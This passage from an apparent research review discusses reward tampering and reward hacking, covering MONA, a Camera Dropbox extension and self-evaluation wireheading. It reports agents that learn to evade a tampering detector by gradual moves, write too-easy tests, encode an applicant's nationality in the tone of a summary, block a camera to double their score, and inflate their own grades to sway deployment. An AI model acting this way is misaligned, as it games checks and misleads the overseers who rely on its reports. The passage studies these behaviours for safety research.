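Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, and judging a separate action reduced tampering further. The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that trained against it learned to escape detection by moving each block a little at a time.

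The proof assumes that tampering raises the score of every action equally, so it fails if the robot can persuade the owner that taping lenses is a particularly good idea. The experiment used a simulated supervisor that had learned from the true rewards, and human supervisors would make more mistakes.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for preventing tricks that take several steps. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. It gets no credit for rewards that arrive later, so it has no reason to set up a trick in advance.

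In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, so almost any program would pass. Models trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better programs. In another experiment, on loan decisions, MONA's protection failed when the overseer's opinion depended on how a fixed copy of the model acted on the agent's work. The agent learned to hint at an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. MONA also doesn't help against tricks that are rewarded immediately, such as pressing a button that gives the agent its whole reward.

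*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a grid world where an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, agents given ordinary training used this trick in 91.5% of cases, while those trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never did. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. Heath trained these agents only briefly, so they may not have learned enough to do anything useful.

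Separating the judge may be less effective when a model has goals beyond its training reward. Africa and Ting warn in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that such a model might inflate its own grades to influence whether developers deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

### What reliable refusal needs

Taken together, these experiments suggest that an agent can reliably refuse a harmful reward if it has the following:

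- Values that the reward hasn't yet changed. The check that looked only one update ahead failed because the agent's values and its behaviour changed together.
- A long enough view. When Opryshko and colleagues simulated too few steps, an agent that stayed at a shortcut could outscore one that was crossing poor squares to reach better ones.
- A fair comparison. In an early version of their method, they compared the retrained copy with the agent as it was. The copy sometimes looked better just because extra training had improved its ordinary skills, which hid the harm.
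- Some experience of the real task before it meets the shortcut. In Box Moving, 300 steps were enough, and none gave no protection.
- A picture of the world that the shortcut can't falsify, as the tomato task showed.
- A judge whose verdict the agent can't improve by tampering. The agent that trained against a detector tampered in 84% of episodes, while the best agent with separate approval did so in 6%.
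- A goal worth protecting. A boat that already values stray points will keep circling for them.
- Protection from the first press. Forecasting begins only after a reward arrives, so an irreversible button has to stay out of reach until the agent can foresee what it does. Even then, the agent may need a commitment device if, as with people's cravings, something faster than its judgement can act first.
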